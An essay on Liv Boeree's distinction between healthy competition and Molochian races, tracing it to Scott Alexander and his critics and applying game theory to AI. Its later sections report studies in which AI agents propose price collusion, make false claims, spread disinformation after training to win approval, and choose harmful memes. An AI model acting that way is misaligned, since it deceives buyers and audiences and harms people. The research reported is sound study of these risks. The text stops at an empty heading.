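# Liv Boeree on healthy competition, Molochian races and the AI race

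## Boeree's idea and its source in "Meditations on Moloch"

Liv Boeree is a British former professional poker player who trained in astrophysics, won a World Series of Poker bracelet and retired from poker in 2019. She now makes videos about game theory and catastrophic risk and hosts Win-Win, a podcast about competition. Her central idea is the distinction between healthy competition, in which players are rewarded for doing what benefits the whole, and Molochian races, in which rivals sacrifice something they all value in order to win and everyone ends up worse off.

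She has presented the idea more in films, talks and interviews than in print. Her first film on the subject, out by the summer of 2023, was about beauty filters on Instagram. In March 2023 she released a 90-minute conversation, now the first episode of Win-Win, with Daniel Schmachtenberger, a philosopher who works on catastrophic risk. They discussed how the goals of corporations and markets diverge from what is good for people, and what AI adds to the problem. Her TED talk, *The Dark Side of Competition in AI* (2023), given in October and put online on 9 November, applied the idea to the companies building AI. She explains her reasoning at greatest length in two podcast interviews, Hear This Idea's *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition*, from about the summer of 2023, and Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023), from November.

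In both interviews, Boeree credits the idea to the blogger Scott Alexander. Moloch is a biblical god to whom worshippers sacrificed their children, and the poet Allen Ginsberg used the name for everything monstrous in modern civilisation. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) borrowed the name from Ginsberg and used it in a game-theoretic sense, for incentives that push rivals into an outcome none of them wants.

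### The fish farms

Alexander calls this situation a multipolar trap. Each of several rivals gains by doing something harmful, whatever the others do, but they are all worse off when they all do it. He gives fourteen examples, including arms races, cancer and the US Congress. He uses numbers to work through one example, which is about a lake.

A thousand competing companies each own one fish farm on the lake, and each farm earns $1,000 a month. Each farm also produces waste that lowers the profit of every farm on the lake, including its own, by $1 a month. With all thousand farms polluting, nobody earns anything. Then someone invents a filter that stops a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. If every farm runs one, each earns $700 a month.

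If one owner, whom Alexander names Steve, switches off his filter, he saves $300, loses $1 to his own waste and earns $999, while everyone else drops to $699. The others notice and start switching off too. When *k* farms run without filters, each of them earns 1,000 − *k* dollars and each farm that still filters earns 700 − *k*. An owner who switches off moves from 700 − *k* to 1,000 − (*k* + 1), a gain of $299 however polluted the lake already is. Each switch-off also costs the other 999 farms $1 each, so the group as a whole loses $700 a month.

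| Farms without a filter | Each farm without a filter earns | Each farm with a filter earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 |
| 999 | $1 | −$299 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – |

Once more than 300 farms have switched off their filters, even those farms earn less than the $700 a month they had at the start. Any one of them would lose another $299 a month by switching its filter back on. The last owner with a working filter loses money every month and can break even only by switching it off too.

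Economists call a cost or benefit of an act that falls on someone other than the person who acts an externality. Of the $1,000 of damage that one farm does, $999 is an externality, which is why an owner can gain from polluting while the farms as a group lose. The lake example is also a thousand-player version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the original, police question two prisoners separately. Each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if they both inform than if neither does. Game theorists call informing "defecting" and keeping quiet "cooperating", so an owner who switches off a filter is defecting.

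Negotiation does not obviously help. Steve's earnings have fallen to $600 by the time 400 farms have switched off their filters, so he asks the other owners to join a voluntary pact. Everybody signs except Mike, who then earns $999 while the signatories earn $699. The pact collapses as the first arrangement did, because every owner wants a pact to exist but would prefer to be the one outside it.

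### What holds the traps back

Alexander draws a general rule from his examples. When rivals compete for something, such as profit, territory or votes, a chance may come up to get more of it by giving up some other value. Those who take the chance outcompete those who refuse. Once all the survivors have taken it, their relative positions are roughly the same as before, but the value is gone. He imagines rats on a rich island who spend their spare time making art. When the population reaches the limit of the food supply, a sect that drops art to forage full time loses slightly fewer members in each generation than the others do. Eventually no rat makes art, even if none of them dislikes it.

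On its own, this process would eliminate everything except competition, but Alexander gives four reasons why it has not gone that far.

Spare resources can ease competition for a while. Animals that find a dead whale on the sea floor live well until their numbers catch up with the food, and Alexander thinks humanity is now in such a period. Physical limits also restrain competition, since even a slaveholder who cares only about output has to let slaves eat and sleep. Sometimes competition happens to reward good things. A coffee plantation struggling to survive will still lose buyers if its coffee gets too bad and pickers if the work gets too harsh. Finally, people can coordinate through agreements they have some way of enforcing. Governments provide this coordination, but so do guilds, religions and students who shun classmates for cheating.

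He trusts only coordination in the long run, because he expects technology to weaken the other three. Drugs and tracking devices get round the physical limits on how hard a master can drive a slave, and robots don't need food or sleep. If minds become software that can copy itself, the copies can multiply until they use up all spare resources. A machine that picks coffee more cheaply than people do removes any commercial reason to keep the plantation's pickers content. If machines replaced people in every job, people would have nothing to offer as workers and little to spend as customers. Technology, such as the internet, also helps people coordinate. But coordination works only while the people coordinating hold most of the power, and a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, would hold it instead.

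The plantation example is the most persuasive part of this argument because it requires no speculative technology. Alexander also imagines a pesticide that raises the yield but makes customers ill without their knowing the cause. Once customers cannot tell what they are buying, the most profitable choice may no longer be good for them. The argument about self-copying minds, by contrast, depends on technology that did not exist when he wrote, and his critics focus on that difference.

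### Why so much has survived

In *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, on his blog Nintil, José Luis Ricón goes through the essay example by example. His main complaint is that Alexander assumes people are wholly selfish. Ricón suggests that if people are only 95% selfish, the outlook is much less bleak. He points to an experiment in which real prisoners played the prisoner's dilemma and often cooperated. Most dilemmas in ordinary life also repeat, so people who cheat have to face the same partners again, and norms develop for the dilemmas that matter.

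Ricón applies this to a country Alexander invented, where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses or objects. Everyone hates the rule, but nobody dares break it. Ricón argues that people could first object within their families. Someone says over dinner that the system is nonsense, the relatives agree and don't kill one another, and word spreads from one trusted circle to the next until the rule collapses.

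Ricón also thinks Alexander has lumped different problems together. In a dollar auction the losing bidder pays too, so people can end up bidding far more than a dollar for a dollar bill. Ricón attributes this to ignorance, which one person can cure by explaining the rules aloud. Corporate subsidies, he argues, survive because their recipients want them. On the claim that governments undercut one another's regulations to attract business, he cites research that found no such undercutting in air pollution or environmental certification, though he allows that there is some evidence of it in labour law. He more or less concedes the example of education, where degrees serve largely as signals to employers, and calls it one of the most Molochian examples around.

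For the fish farms, Ricón proposes a contract that binds nobody until everybody has signed, with a court to fine any owner who later switches off his filter. This fixes the flaw in Steve's pact, which Mike could stay out of and collect $999. If Mike refuses to sign Ricón's contract, it never takes effect, and he earns nothing along with everyone else. But this gives each of the thousand owners a veto, and one of them could demand a payment from each of the others before signing. Ricón replies that the lake's total earnings stay at $700,000 whoever pays whom, and that a court would have to settle who had the right to pollute in the first place.

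The contract is a better answer than the point about selfishness, at least on this lake. Suppose that "95% selfish" means that an owner values a neighbour's dollar at five cents. Switching off his filter still gains him $299, and he counts the harm to his neighbours as only about $50. He would have to value their money at roughly 30 cents on the dollar before he left the filter on out of kindness. Cooperation therefore depends mostly on the court, and a court-enforced agreement is what Alexander means by coordination. Alexander and Ricón are closer than the title of Ricón's reply suggests. They differ over how often people can find or build an enforcer. Courts can enforce a contract on a lake inside one country, but rival states have nothing so reliable. For that case, Ricón cites the shrinking of nuclear stockpiles and the fact that some countries live happily without armies.

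Zvi Mowshowitz makes a different reply in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, on his blog, thezvi. He argues that people who despair over the essay implicitly assume perfect competition, which economists define as a market with large numbers of buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and exit, full knowledge and no transport costs. Under those conditions the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit, so sellers cannot afford to keep any value that costs money. Yet many such values survive. Coffee is not regularly poisoned, few employers pay only the minimum wage, and most military budgets are a reasonable share of the economy. Real competition must therefore be much less than perfect, and sacrificing everything for an advantage is seldom the winning strategy.

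This account of the present is hard to fault, and Alexander would accept much of it, since he too says that we live in unusually lucky times. It bears less on his forecast, and neither critic extends the argument to advanced AI. Mowshowitz concedes that the reassurance fails against artificial general intelligence (AI that can do anything the human mind can) or any other very strong optimiser. Ricón says that people are mostly safe until superintelligence and self-copying minds arrive, and leaves those as problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.

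### What Boeree kept and what she changed

Boeree took the name, the image of sacrifice and the fish farm example from "Meditations on Moloch". She retells the fish farm example in Hear This Idea, along with a simpler one about a seated concert. A few people at the front stand up for a better view, so those behind them have to stand too. Soon everyone is standing, with tired legs and no better view than before. She calls a multipolar trap a "Moloch trap".

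She also kept the personification, but for a different reason. Neither writer believes in a demon. Alexander thinks that picturing the system as a person shows how unlike a person it is, because everybody hates the result but nobody chose it. Boeree finds it practical because people remember things through stories with heroes and villains, and a villain with a face gives them something to point at and organise against, unlike a phrase such as "coordination problem". The danger is that people will then look for a culprit. She agreed with her interviewer on Hear This Idea, who remarked that this monster has no head to cut off.

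Boeree is much warmer towards competition than Alexander is. She calls it neutral and says everything depends on the incentives inside it. Alexander's essay already contains the beginnings of this view. He counts it among civilisation's greatest advances that companies and politicians win partly by satisfying customers and voters, but he treats this as a fragile exception, while Boeree makes it half of her theory.

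Boeree also gives the players' state of mind a larger role than Alexander does. In his account, the businessman in a cutthroat market has no choice. She told Clearer Thinking that it often takes a few people selfish enough to do the harmful thing first, and that some traps are harder to escape than others. Her example is beauty filters. Filtered photographs of her got more likes on Instagram, and seeing the filtered version of a picture she had loved made her stop liking the original. Other influencers told her that the filters made them feel terrible too, but they kept using them because they assumed their rivals did. Yet Boeree gained followers when she spoke out against the filters. She says a country facing a nuclear-armed enemy is not free to opt out in the same way.

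So she thinks people can escape a trap either by changing the rules or by getting the players to see where the game is heading and accept a small loss now. In the lake example, understanding the trap is not enough, because an owner who understands it still gains $299 by switching off the water filter. The owner also needs some concern for the neighbours, or customers who reward restraint. Boeree's stand on beauty filters benefited her because her audience rewarded it. Mowshowitz reaches a similar view by a different route. He asserts, while admitting that he has not yet made the case, that people usually sacrifice what they value so that others will see them do it, and that the sacrifice almost never makes them more efficient.

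Boeree and Alexander differ most in where they place their hopes. "Only another god can kill Moloch," Alexander writes, and the god he has in mind is a superintelligence. He expects machines to design smarter machines, improving so fast that one might get far ahead of everybody else and permanently suppress all competition. If that machine shared human values, it could protect them forever. He thinks humanity would be lost if several such machines arrived together.

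Boeree places her hope in people. She argues that early human groups punished members who took more than their share, and that people cooperate more naturally than their reputation suggests. Governments have since used treaties to escape some very large traps, such as when they banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. She is also encouraged by how many people now understand the problem, many of them through Alexander's essay. But she told Clearer Thinking that her optimism depended partly on how well she had slept, and she does not claim to have a solution.

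Boeree's answer is less complete than Alexander's because she does not say who would handle enforcement in the hardest cases. Alexander's answer depends on somebody building the most powerful machine in history and getting its values right. By 2023, Boeree considered the race to build that machine Molochian too.

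## What separates healthy competition from a Molochian race

When Spencer Greenberg asked Boeree on Clearer Thinking what separates healthy competition from a Molochian race, she said a contest is healthy if each player's incentives are aligned with the good of the whole. Social media companies now compete to hold people's attention for as long as possible. She would call the same commercial rivalry healthy if the winners were instead the companies that best explained complicated subjects and left their users happy.

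Boeree sometimes calls healthy contests "positive-sum", but she uses the term loosely. In game theory, a game is zero-sum if the players' gains and losses always cancel out, as in chess, where one player's win is the other's loss. Effects on anyone else don't count. Boeree wants to include them, along with whatever the players take away besides the result. She told Hear This Idea that she likes to call even chess positive-sum, because the players may learn something or become friends. She prefers the word "healthy" because it is more intuitive and doesn't provoke "angry game theorists". It also avoids a confusion her interviewer pointed out: a game can offer large gains from cooperation and still lead the players to waste them.

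### Doping, beauty filters, standing crowds and poker

The Olympics are Boeree's standard example of healthy competition. The number of medals is fixed, but the Games entertain people in almost every country and give them something to share. Greenberg objected that the Games also produce doping scandals, and Boeree agreed. If every athlete dopes, the rankings stay much as they were and everyone has taken a health risk. The Games can do more good than harm and still reward doping, so the test works better when applied to each thing a contest rewards than to the contest as a whole.

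Boeree used doping to explain the conditions that encourage a trap: poor information about other players, large prizes, small penalties, no oversight and many players. Some of these conditions reinforce each other. She imagined a runner who thinks each of 30 opponents has only a 5% chance of cheating. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one opponent is cheating is about 79%. Against seven opponents it would be 30%, so a larger field makes it easier for runners to talk themselves into doping.

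Suspicion matters less on Alexander's lake, where polluting is more profitable whatever the neighbours do. Some athletes, though, would stay clean if they knew their rivals were clean. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the others do. Reliable drug tests could keep these athletes clean just by reassuring them that their rivals are too. Others would dope even if everyone else were clean. To deter them, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection has to outweigh what they expect to gain.

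Beauty filters harm both the influencers who use them and their followers, who compare themselves with an artificial face. Yet filtered pictures get more likes, which suggests that viewers prefer them, at least in the moment. Someone who trusted the likes would judge filters differently from Boeree, who trusts the judgement people make later. She told Clearer Thinking that she enjoys scrolling through Instagram while she is doing it but afterwards regrets losing two hours.

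The crowd that ends up standing at a concert is a simpler case, because no outsiders are affected and every spectator would rather that everyone sat down. The harm is trivial, but "Molochian" describes how a contest goes wrong, so the term applies to this case as well as to a nuclear arms race.

Poker is as cutthroat as any of these, and every dollar a player wins comes from another player. Boeree defended it in *Liv Boeree*, an episode of the physician Eric Topol's podcast Ground Truths. She said a ruthless mindset is useful in a game with clear boundaries, where everyone has opted in and there is little harm to the wider world. She is less sure about poker as a whole. She thinks the world is probably better off with it, but that for some people learning to play was the worst thing that ever happened to them. She also doesn't treat consent as sufficient. She told Hear This Idea that paying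 homeless people to fight each other was exploitative because they needed the money.

### A trap that is good for the customers

In the doping, filter and concert cases, what is bad for the rivals is bad overall, but that isn't always so. Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them $6 a unit. If both charge $10, they sell 100 units between them and share a profit of $400. If both charge $9, they sell 120 units and share $360. If only one shop cuts its price, it gets all the customers.

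| Prices | First shop's profit | Second shop's profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $10 | $200 | $200 | – |
| First charges $9, second charges $10 | $360 | $0 | $110 |
| Both charge $9 | $180 | $180 | $110 |

Each shop earns more by charging $9, whatever the other does, but both earn less when both do it, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. The buyers, however, save $1 on each of the 100 units they would have bought anyway. They also buy 20 more units, which are worth between $9 and $10 each to them, for an average gain of about 50 cents per unit. The buyers gain $110 in all and the shops lose $40, so society is $70 better off.

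Whether a contest that traps the rivals is Molochian therefore depends on who counts as "the whole". The price war is a Moloch trap if only the shops count, but healthy competition if their customers count too. Including the people who live near the factory could reverse the answer again. If making each unit did them more than $3.50 of damage, the damage from the 20 extra units would exceed the $70 gain.

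When rivals escape a price war, their customers pay more. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied a simulation in which AI agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, ran competing vending-machine businesses on their own for a year. In one email, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 invited a competitor to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, to "keep margins healthy for everyone", meaning the sellers. Li and colleagues classed such offers as misaligned and refusing them as good for competition. AI sellers may also keep prices high without such offers. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that some AI pricing agents kept prices above the competitive level even when the goods were identical and the cheapest seller won every customer.

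Ricón is more sympathetic to agreements between rivals. On Nintil, he describes manufacturers of cathode-ray tubes, the bulky screens in old televisions, who formed a cartel to reduce production in an orderly way as demand fell. He argues that cartels need not harm the public, because if they did, newcomers could profit by entering the market. In the two-shop example, his argument holds only if a third shop can open.

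Price wars can also go too far. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), five firms run by AI agents sold the same product for 365 simulated days to customers who chose the cheapest firm they could see. Competition drove firms into bankruptcy at rates that depended on which model ran them. Customers gain little from a low price if it leaves only one seller, who can then raise it.

The conditions Boeree lists also make cartels hard to sustain. When there are many sellers, secret discounts and nobody to punish a price-cutter, prices tend to fall. So her list helps predict when cooperation will break down, but it doesn't show whether the breakdown is bad.

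### Objections to the test

Boeree concedes that her test needs a prior view of what is good. "This is where we need moral philosophy," she told Clearer Thinking. She suggested comparing everyone's wellbeing before and after the game, but called this speculative and relied instead on the claim that most people can tell a good outcome from a bad one. That claim is enough to judge the standing crowd, because everybody is worse off by their own standards. In the price war, some people gain and others lose, and the $70 figure is based on the assumption that a dollar matters equally to a buyer and a shopkeeper. If a shopkeeper's dollar were given more than 2.75 times the weight of a buyer's, the price cut would count as a net harm.

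Boeree's test for unhealthy competition concerns rewards, which people can examine before anything has gone wrong, as with the fish farms. But she sometimes seems to label contests by how they turned out. When Greenberg asked about one-party states, she said that a dictatorship won by ruthlessness was probably the result of a Molochian process, but that a benevolent one was "technically not Molochian", because the end state is desirable. She also called Moloch "arguably" the source of the world's biggest problems, and a term used that broadly explains very little. Her test does exclude some evils, however, and she agreed with Greenberg that a serial killer who enjoys hurting people is outside the scope of Moloch.

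Ricón's complaint that Alexander lumps different problems together is harder to answer, and it applies to Boeree too. She gives tragedies of the commons, coordination problems and arms races the same name, but they need different remedies. A tax on waste makes a polluter pay for an externality, but it doesn't help the people who drink Alexander's contaminated coffee, who need testing and honest labels. Rival states in an arms race need limits, and a way to check that the other side is keeping them. Ricón adds that some problems aren't traps at all. The owners of dangerous sweatshops may simply not care about their workers, in which case a pact among them wouldn't help, because none of them wants one. He would make owners tell workers about the risks.

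The best defence of a term as broad as "Moloch" is that real cases often combine several problems. Doping, for example, involves hidden information, harm to honest competitors and an arms race. Looking for the reward that drives the harm is a sensible start, but choosing a remedy requires a more specific diagnosis than the term provides.

### Adding AI to a contest that is already misaligned

Boeree expects AI to make existing misalignment worse. AI can serve almost any goal, so somebody will use it wherever it can make money. She asked Hear This Idea's listeners to imagine AI that markets alcohol more effectively, or that helps meth dealers sell as much meth as possible. The dealers profit while others suffer, and they are not caught in a trap they regret, so her test covers more than Alexander's multipolar traps do. AI can also speed up useful work, and she mentions clean energy, but she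 told Topol that "the last thing you want is more speed" when a trajectory is pointing in the wrong direction.

The most direct experiment on this claim is *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which takes its name from Alexander's essay. El and Zou trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, each with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions. Another AI system, playing 20 characters, chose between them, and El and Zou trained the model on the version that most of the characters preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the characters' comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material throughout.

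El and Zou then had the trained models compete against their untrained versions on new material, and used another AI system to check the messages for harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback. "Gain" is how many percentage points the trained model's share of wins was above 50%, and the other figures are the percentages of messages with each problem before and after training.

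| Problem | Qwen: gain | Qwen: before → after | Llama: gain | Llama: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.5 | 0.91 → 1.27 | 5.9 | 2.28 → 2.60 |
| Election disinformation | 3.0 | 5.70 → 7.23 | 4.9 | 5.08 → 6.41 |
| Populist election rhetoric | 3.0 | 26.69 → 29.87 | 4.9 | 23.02 → 24.97 |
| Social media disinformation | 7.5 | 1.66 → 4.79 | 2.4 | 7.78 → 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | 7.5 | 1.60 → 1.86 | 2.4 | 0.98 → 1.37 |

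Nine of the ten rates rose. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled, though more than 95% of the posts were still free of it. Llama's posts became more popular, but disinformation in them fell by more than a quarter. "Disinformation" here meant any number or quantitative claim that was not in the source. For example, one post put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the figure in the article was at least 78.

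The advantage also shrank when both competing models had been trained. Models trained with text feedback beat untrained ones by an average of 3 to 5 points, depending on the task, but beat models trained without that feedback by only 0.2 to 1.6 points. This fits Alexander's principle that rivals who all make the same sacrifice end up roughly where they started.

It is less clear that the harmful content won the contests. Llama's misleading sales claims rose by about 3 pitches in every 1,000, far too few to account for most of its 5.9-point gain. A seller might have been able to remove the extra false claims and keep nearly all of the advantage. If so, the harm was a by-product of training, and sellers did not have to choose between honesty and sales. El and Zou also compared the trained models only with untrained ones. Training on randomly chosen messages would have shown how much of the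 harm came from competing for approval rather than from retraining itself.

A simulated audience lets researchers repeat the same contest thousands of times and change one thing at a time. It can also predict some human choices. When El and Zou showed pairs of sales pitches to real people, the participants picked the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the share in the simulation. But neither audience could discover that a product was not as described, return it or warn other buyers. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrication because they can draw on outside knowledge. The results also depended on how the simulated audience was described. When El and Zou replaced the characters' life stories with basic facts such as age and income, misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric still increased, but on average election disinformation did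 not change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

Later experiments have used stronger models without training them to win. In the vending-machine simulation, Li and colleagues examined 2,583 emails between agents running on 13 leading models. The agents' instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited deception. The researchers classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned. About two thirds of those contained false factual claims, and about a fifth involved collusion. An agent that had recently received a misaligned email from a competitor had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. This is weak evidence that competition causes dishonesty, because the study had no comparison group of agents that emailed each other without competing. Many of the false statements may also have been mistakes. Where the agents' reasoning was available, it confirmed a misaligned intention in only 15% of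 the flagged emails.

However, competition can produce bad results without bad intentions. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), market selection favoured agents that were cheap to run and gave useless answers. Nobody had told the agents what the market rewarded, so they could not have been pursuing it.

An experiment with different rules had a more encouraging result. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *MemeEconomy*, had AI agents earn points by choosing memes to post online. Harmful memes, such as those with slurs or invented claims about public figures, were often worth the most points. But simulated moderators removed 30% of them, which made them the worse choice on average. When ten agents on different models competed, the three that chose the fewest harmful memes took the top three places, and the two that chose the most came last. The bottom two were also small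 models, so ability may explain part of the ranking. Even so, Sakib and colleagues calculated that nine of the ten would have scored higher had they chosen harmless, funny memes instead of harmful ones.

By Boeree's test, the rules of that contest were fairly healthy because they rewarded restraint, but the agents still chose harmful memes. In separate trials, when Sakib and colleagues told agents that they had to reach a target to survive, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by an average of 15 percentage points. The agents knew that moderators might remove harmful posts, but they seem to have overestimated the rewards from posting them. Because the agents behaved badly under fairly healthy incentives, "unhealthy" is not merely another label for bad conduct. Correcting the rewards may also not be enough if the players misjudge them.

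## Is the contest between AI companies a Molochian race?

In her TED talk, Boeree argues that AI companies have fallen into the same trap as influencers who use beauty filters. The first company to build a very powerful AI stands to gain enormously, and safety testing takes time. A chief executive may trust their own team to build the technology safely but fear that a less careful rival will deploy first. So the company speeds up, its rivals do the same, and they all test less than they would if everyone could slow down together. Investors who want quick returns add to the pressure.

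Boeree thinks the attitude of some leaders makes this worse. In the talk she quoted an unnamed chief executive boasting about making a competitor dance. It was Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who said of Google, "I want people to know we made them dance." Boeree told Topol in January 2024 that the remark reminded her of herself in her early twenties, when she was learning to be ruthless at poker. She doesn't want that mindset in people building something they may be unable to control. But she added that even perfectly enlightened leaders would face the same dilemma, because they couldn't count on their rivals to be careful.

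The argument depends on AI being hard to make safe. Boeree told Topol that if it were trivially easy to align powerful AI with "the best of humanity" and minimise accidents, she would want more competition, because everyone would get the benefits sooner. That condition is stricter than the usual meaning of AI alignment, which is making a system do what its developers and users intend. A perfectly obedient system could still help a terrorist design a pathogen, which Boeree also worries about.

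The difficulty of making AI safe could also fall anywhere between trivial and impossible. Suppose making a new system safe takes six months of extra work. A company with a year's lead can do the work and still finish first, but a company with a two-month lead has to choose between safety and winning. So the danger depends on both how close the race is and how hard the safety work is.

### A mathematical model of the race

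*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented a mathematical version of Boeree's argument ten years before her talk. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

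A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, is how much the team minds losing. If *e* is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. But in one case out of *n* the team would have won anyway, and the cut has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), so teams cut their safety to that level. If the formula gives 1 or more, they stay fully safe.

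With five teams, a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Each team has a one-in-five chance of finishing first, the same as if all five were fully careful, so they have given up safety without gaining an advantage, as in a Molochian race. If the enmity were 0.5, the chance of disaster would fall to 20%.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when the teams know more. For the same maximum capability and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

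| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in every row, and so does knowing something about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leading team that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

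Both patterns have exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability and capability matters greatly, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. When enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

The finding about information only seems to contradict Boeree, who lists poor information about other players among the conditions that encourage traps. She is thinking of information about conduct, such as whether a runner's rivals are doping. In the model, the teams can already work out how their rivals will behave, but they may or may not know how capable those rivals are. A company might be reassured to learn that its competitor tests every system for six months, and alarmed to learn that the same competitor is only a month behind.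 An inspector who checked the testing might well discover both. But keeping capabilities secret can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs, as Armstrong and colleagues note.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

In a simpler example, two companies each choose to be careful or to rush, and the outcome depends heavily on the payoff for rushing alone. The table shows the example with that payoff set at 4 and then at 2, listing company A's payoff before company B's.

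| Company A | Company B | Rushing alone pays 4 | Rushing alone pays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Careful | Rushes | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Rushes | Careful | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Rushes | Rushes | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

When a company gets 4 by rushing alone, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both rush and get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both were careful. Trust doesn't help, because a company certain that its rival would be careful would still get 4 by rushing instead of 3.

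When the payoff for rushing alone is 2, the game becomes an assurance game, like the one between athletes who would stay clean if they knew their rivals were clean. With these payoffs, a company should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too.

The lower payoff could reflect the danger. Suppose a company that rushes alone gets 4 if nothing goes wrong and −6 if there is a disaster. A one-in-five chance of disaster then lowers its average payoff to 2.

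Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make this argument about states racing to build superintelligence. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that assumption and argue that it makes racing self-defeating. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the data centres before the project finished. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the AI could use it to seize power at home. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war.

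Katzke and Futerman argue that states that understand all this will race only if they think their rivals will. In their example, the American government sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. An agreement that brought the chance of China building one below 10% would reverse the decision, even for a government that cared only about its own survival.

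Their payoff table appears to contain an error. It gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to the state that races, which would make holding back always the best choice, but their text describes an assurance game. With those two numbers swapped, their game is the one in the right-hand column above, except that mutual restraint is worth 10 instead of 3. A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in nine. The numbers are only illustrative, but in this kind of game, states need less trust to avoid a race when the race looks worse to them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

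The argument is weaker for companies, which can make a lot of money from products far short of superintelligence. If a chatbot harms some of its users, the company that rushed it out bears only part of the harm. So the payoff from rushing alone may well be 4 for this year's product, even if it would be 2 or less for a superintelligence.

In Boeree's account, the size of the prize gives a company a reason to rush even when its rivals are careful, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But the chief executive in her talk speeds up only out of fear of a less careful rival, as in an assurance game.

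### What if the rivals don't want to slow down?

Holden Karnofsky thinks neither game describes the AI race. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI safety, and now advises Anthropic on the risks of advanced AI. In a July 2025 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argued that too many of the people building AI don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the danger, and others may accept it for a chance to win. If Anthropic dropped out, he said, its rivals would be delighted and could recruit more easily. Even if everyone who shared his worries left the industry, he would expect only a slight slowdown.

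In the two-company example, a company that thinks the danger is imaginary might value a race at 3.5, more than the 3 it would get if both were careful. It would then refuse a joint slowdown even if it trusted its rival completely. The worried company would get 0 by being careful and 1 by rushing, so it would rush too, but it wouldn't be betraying any wish the two companies shared. Karnofsky compares a company in this position to someone in the wilderness who tries to kill the tigers that are trying to kill them, and says that this person "didn't just defect in a prisoner's dilemma".

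The comparison is too favorable to the company. Killing a tiger leaves one fewer tiger, but a company that joins the race adds a competitor, which usually raises the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But the model assumes that every team fears disaster equally, so it doesn't cover the case where one unusually careful team joins several reckless ones. Karnofsky also has a personal interest in the answer. He is married to Anthropic's president, which gives him a large financial stake in the company, as his interviewer, Wiblin, points out in a summary of the episode.

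Wiblin suggested that the prisoner's dilemma might have fitted the industry better around 2019 to 2021, when there were fewer companies and their leaders were more anxious. Karnofsky partly agreed. Wiblin also suggested that some leaders might be more worried than they admitted in public. Karnofsky doubted it, and warned that people who say in private that they wish they could slow down may not mean it. He said he would be astonished if Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people working on AI in China secretly felt that way.

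If Karnofsky is right, the AI race is not the trap that Boeree described in her talk, because some of the players would choose to race anyway. Nadella's boast, which Boeree herself quoted, does not sound reluctant. The race could still be unhealthy competition by her general test, which also covers rivals who have no regrets about competing, such as the meth dealers in her example.

### Do the companies want to slow down?

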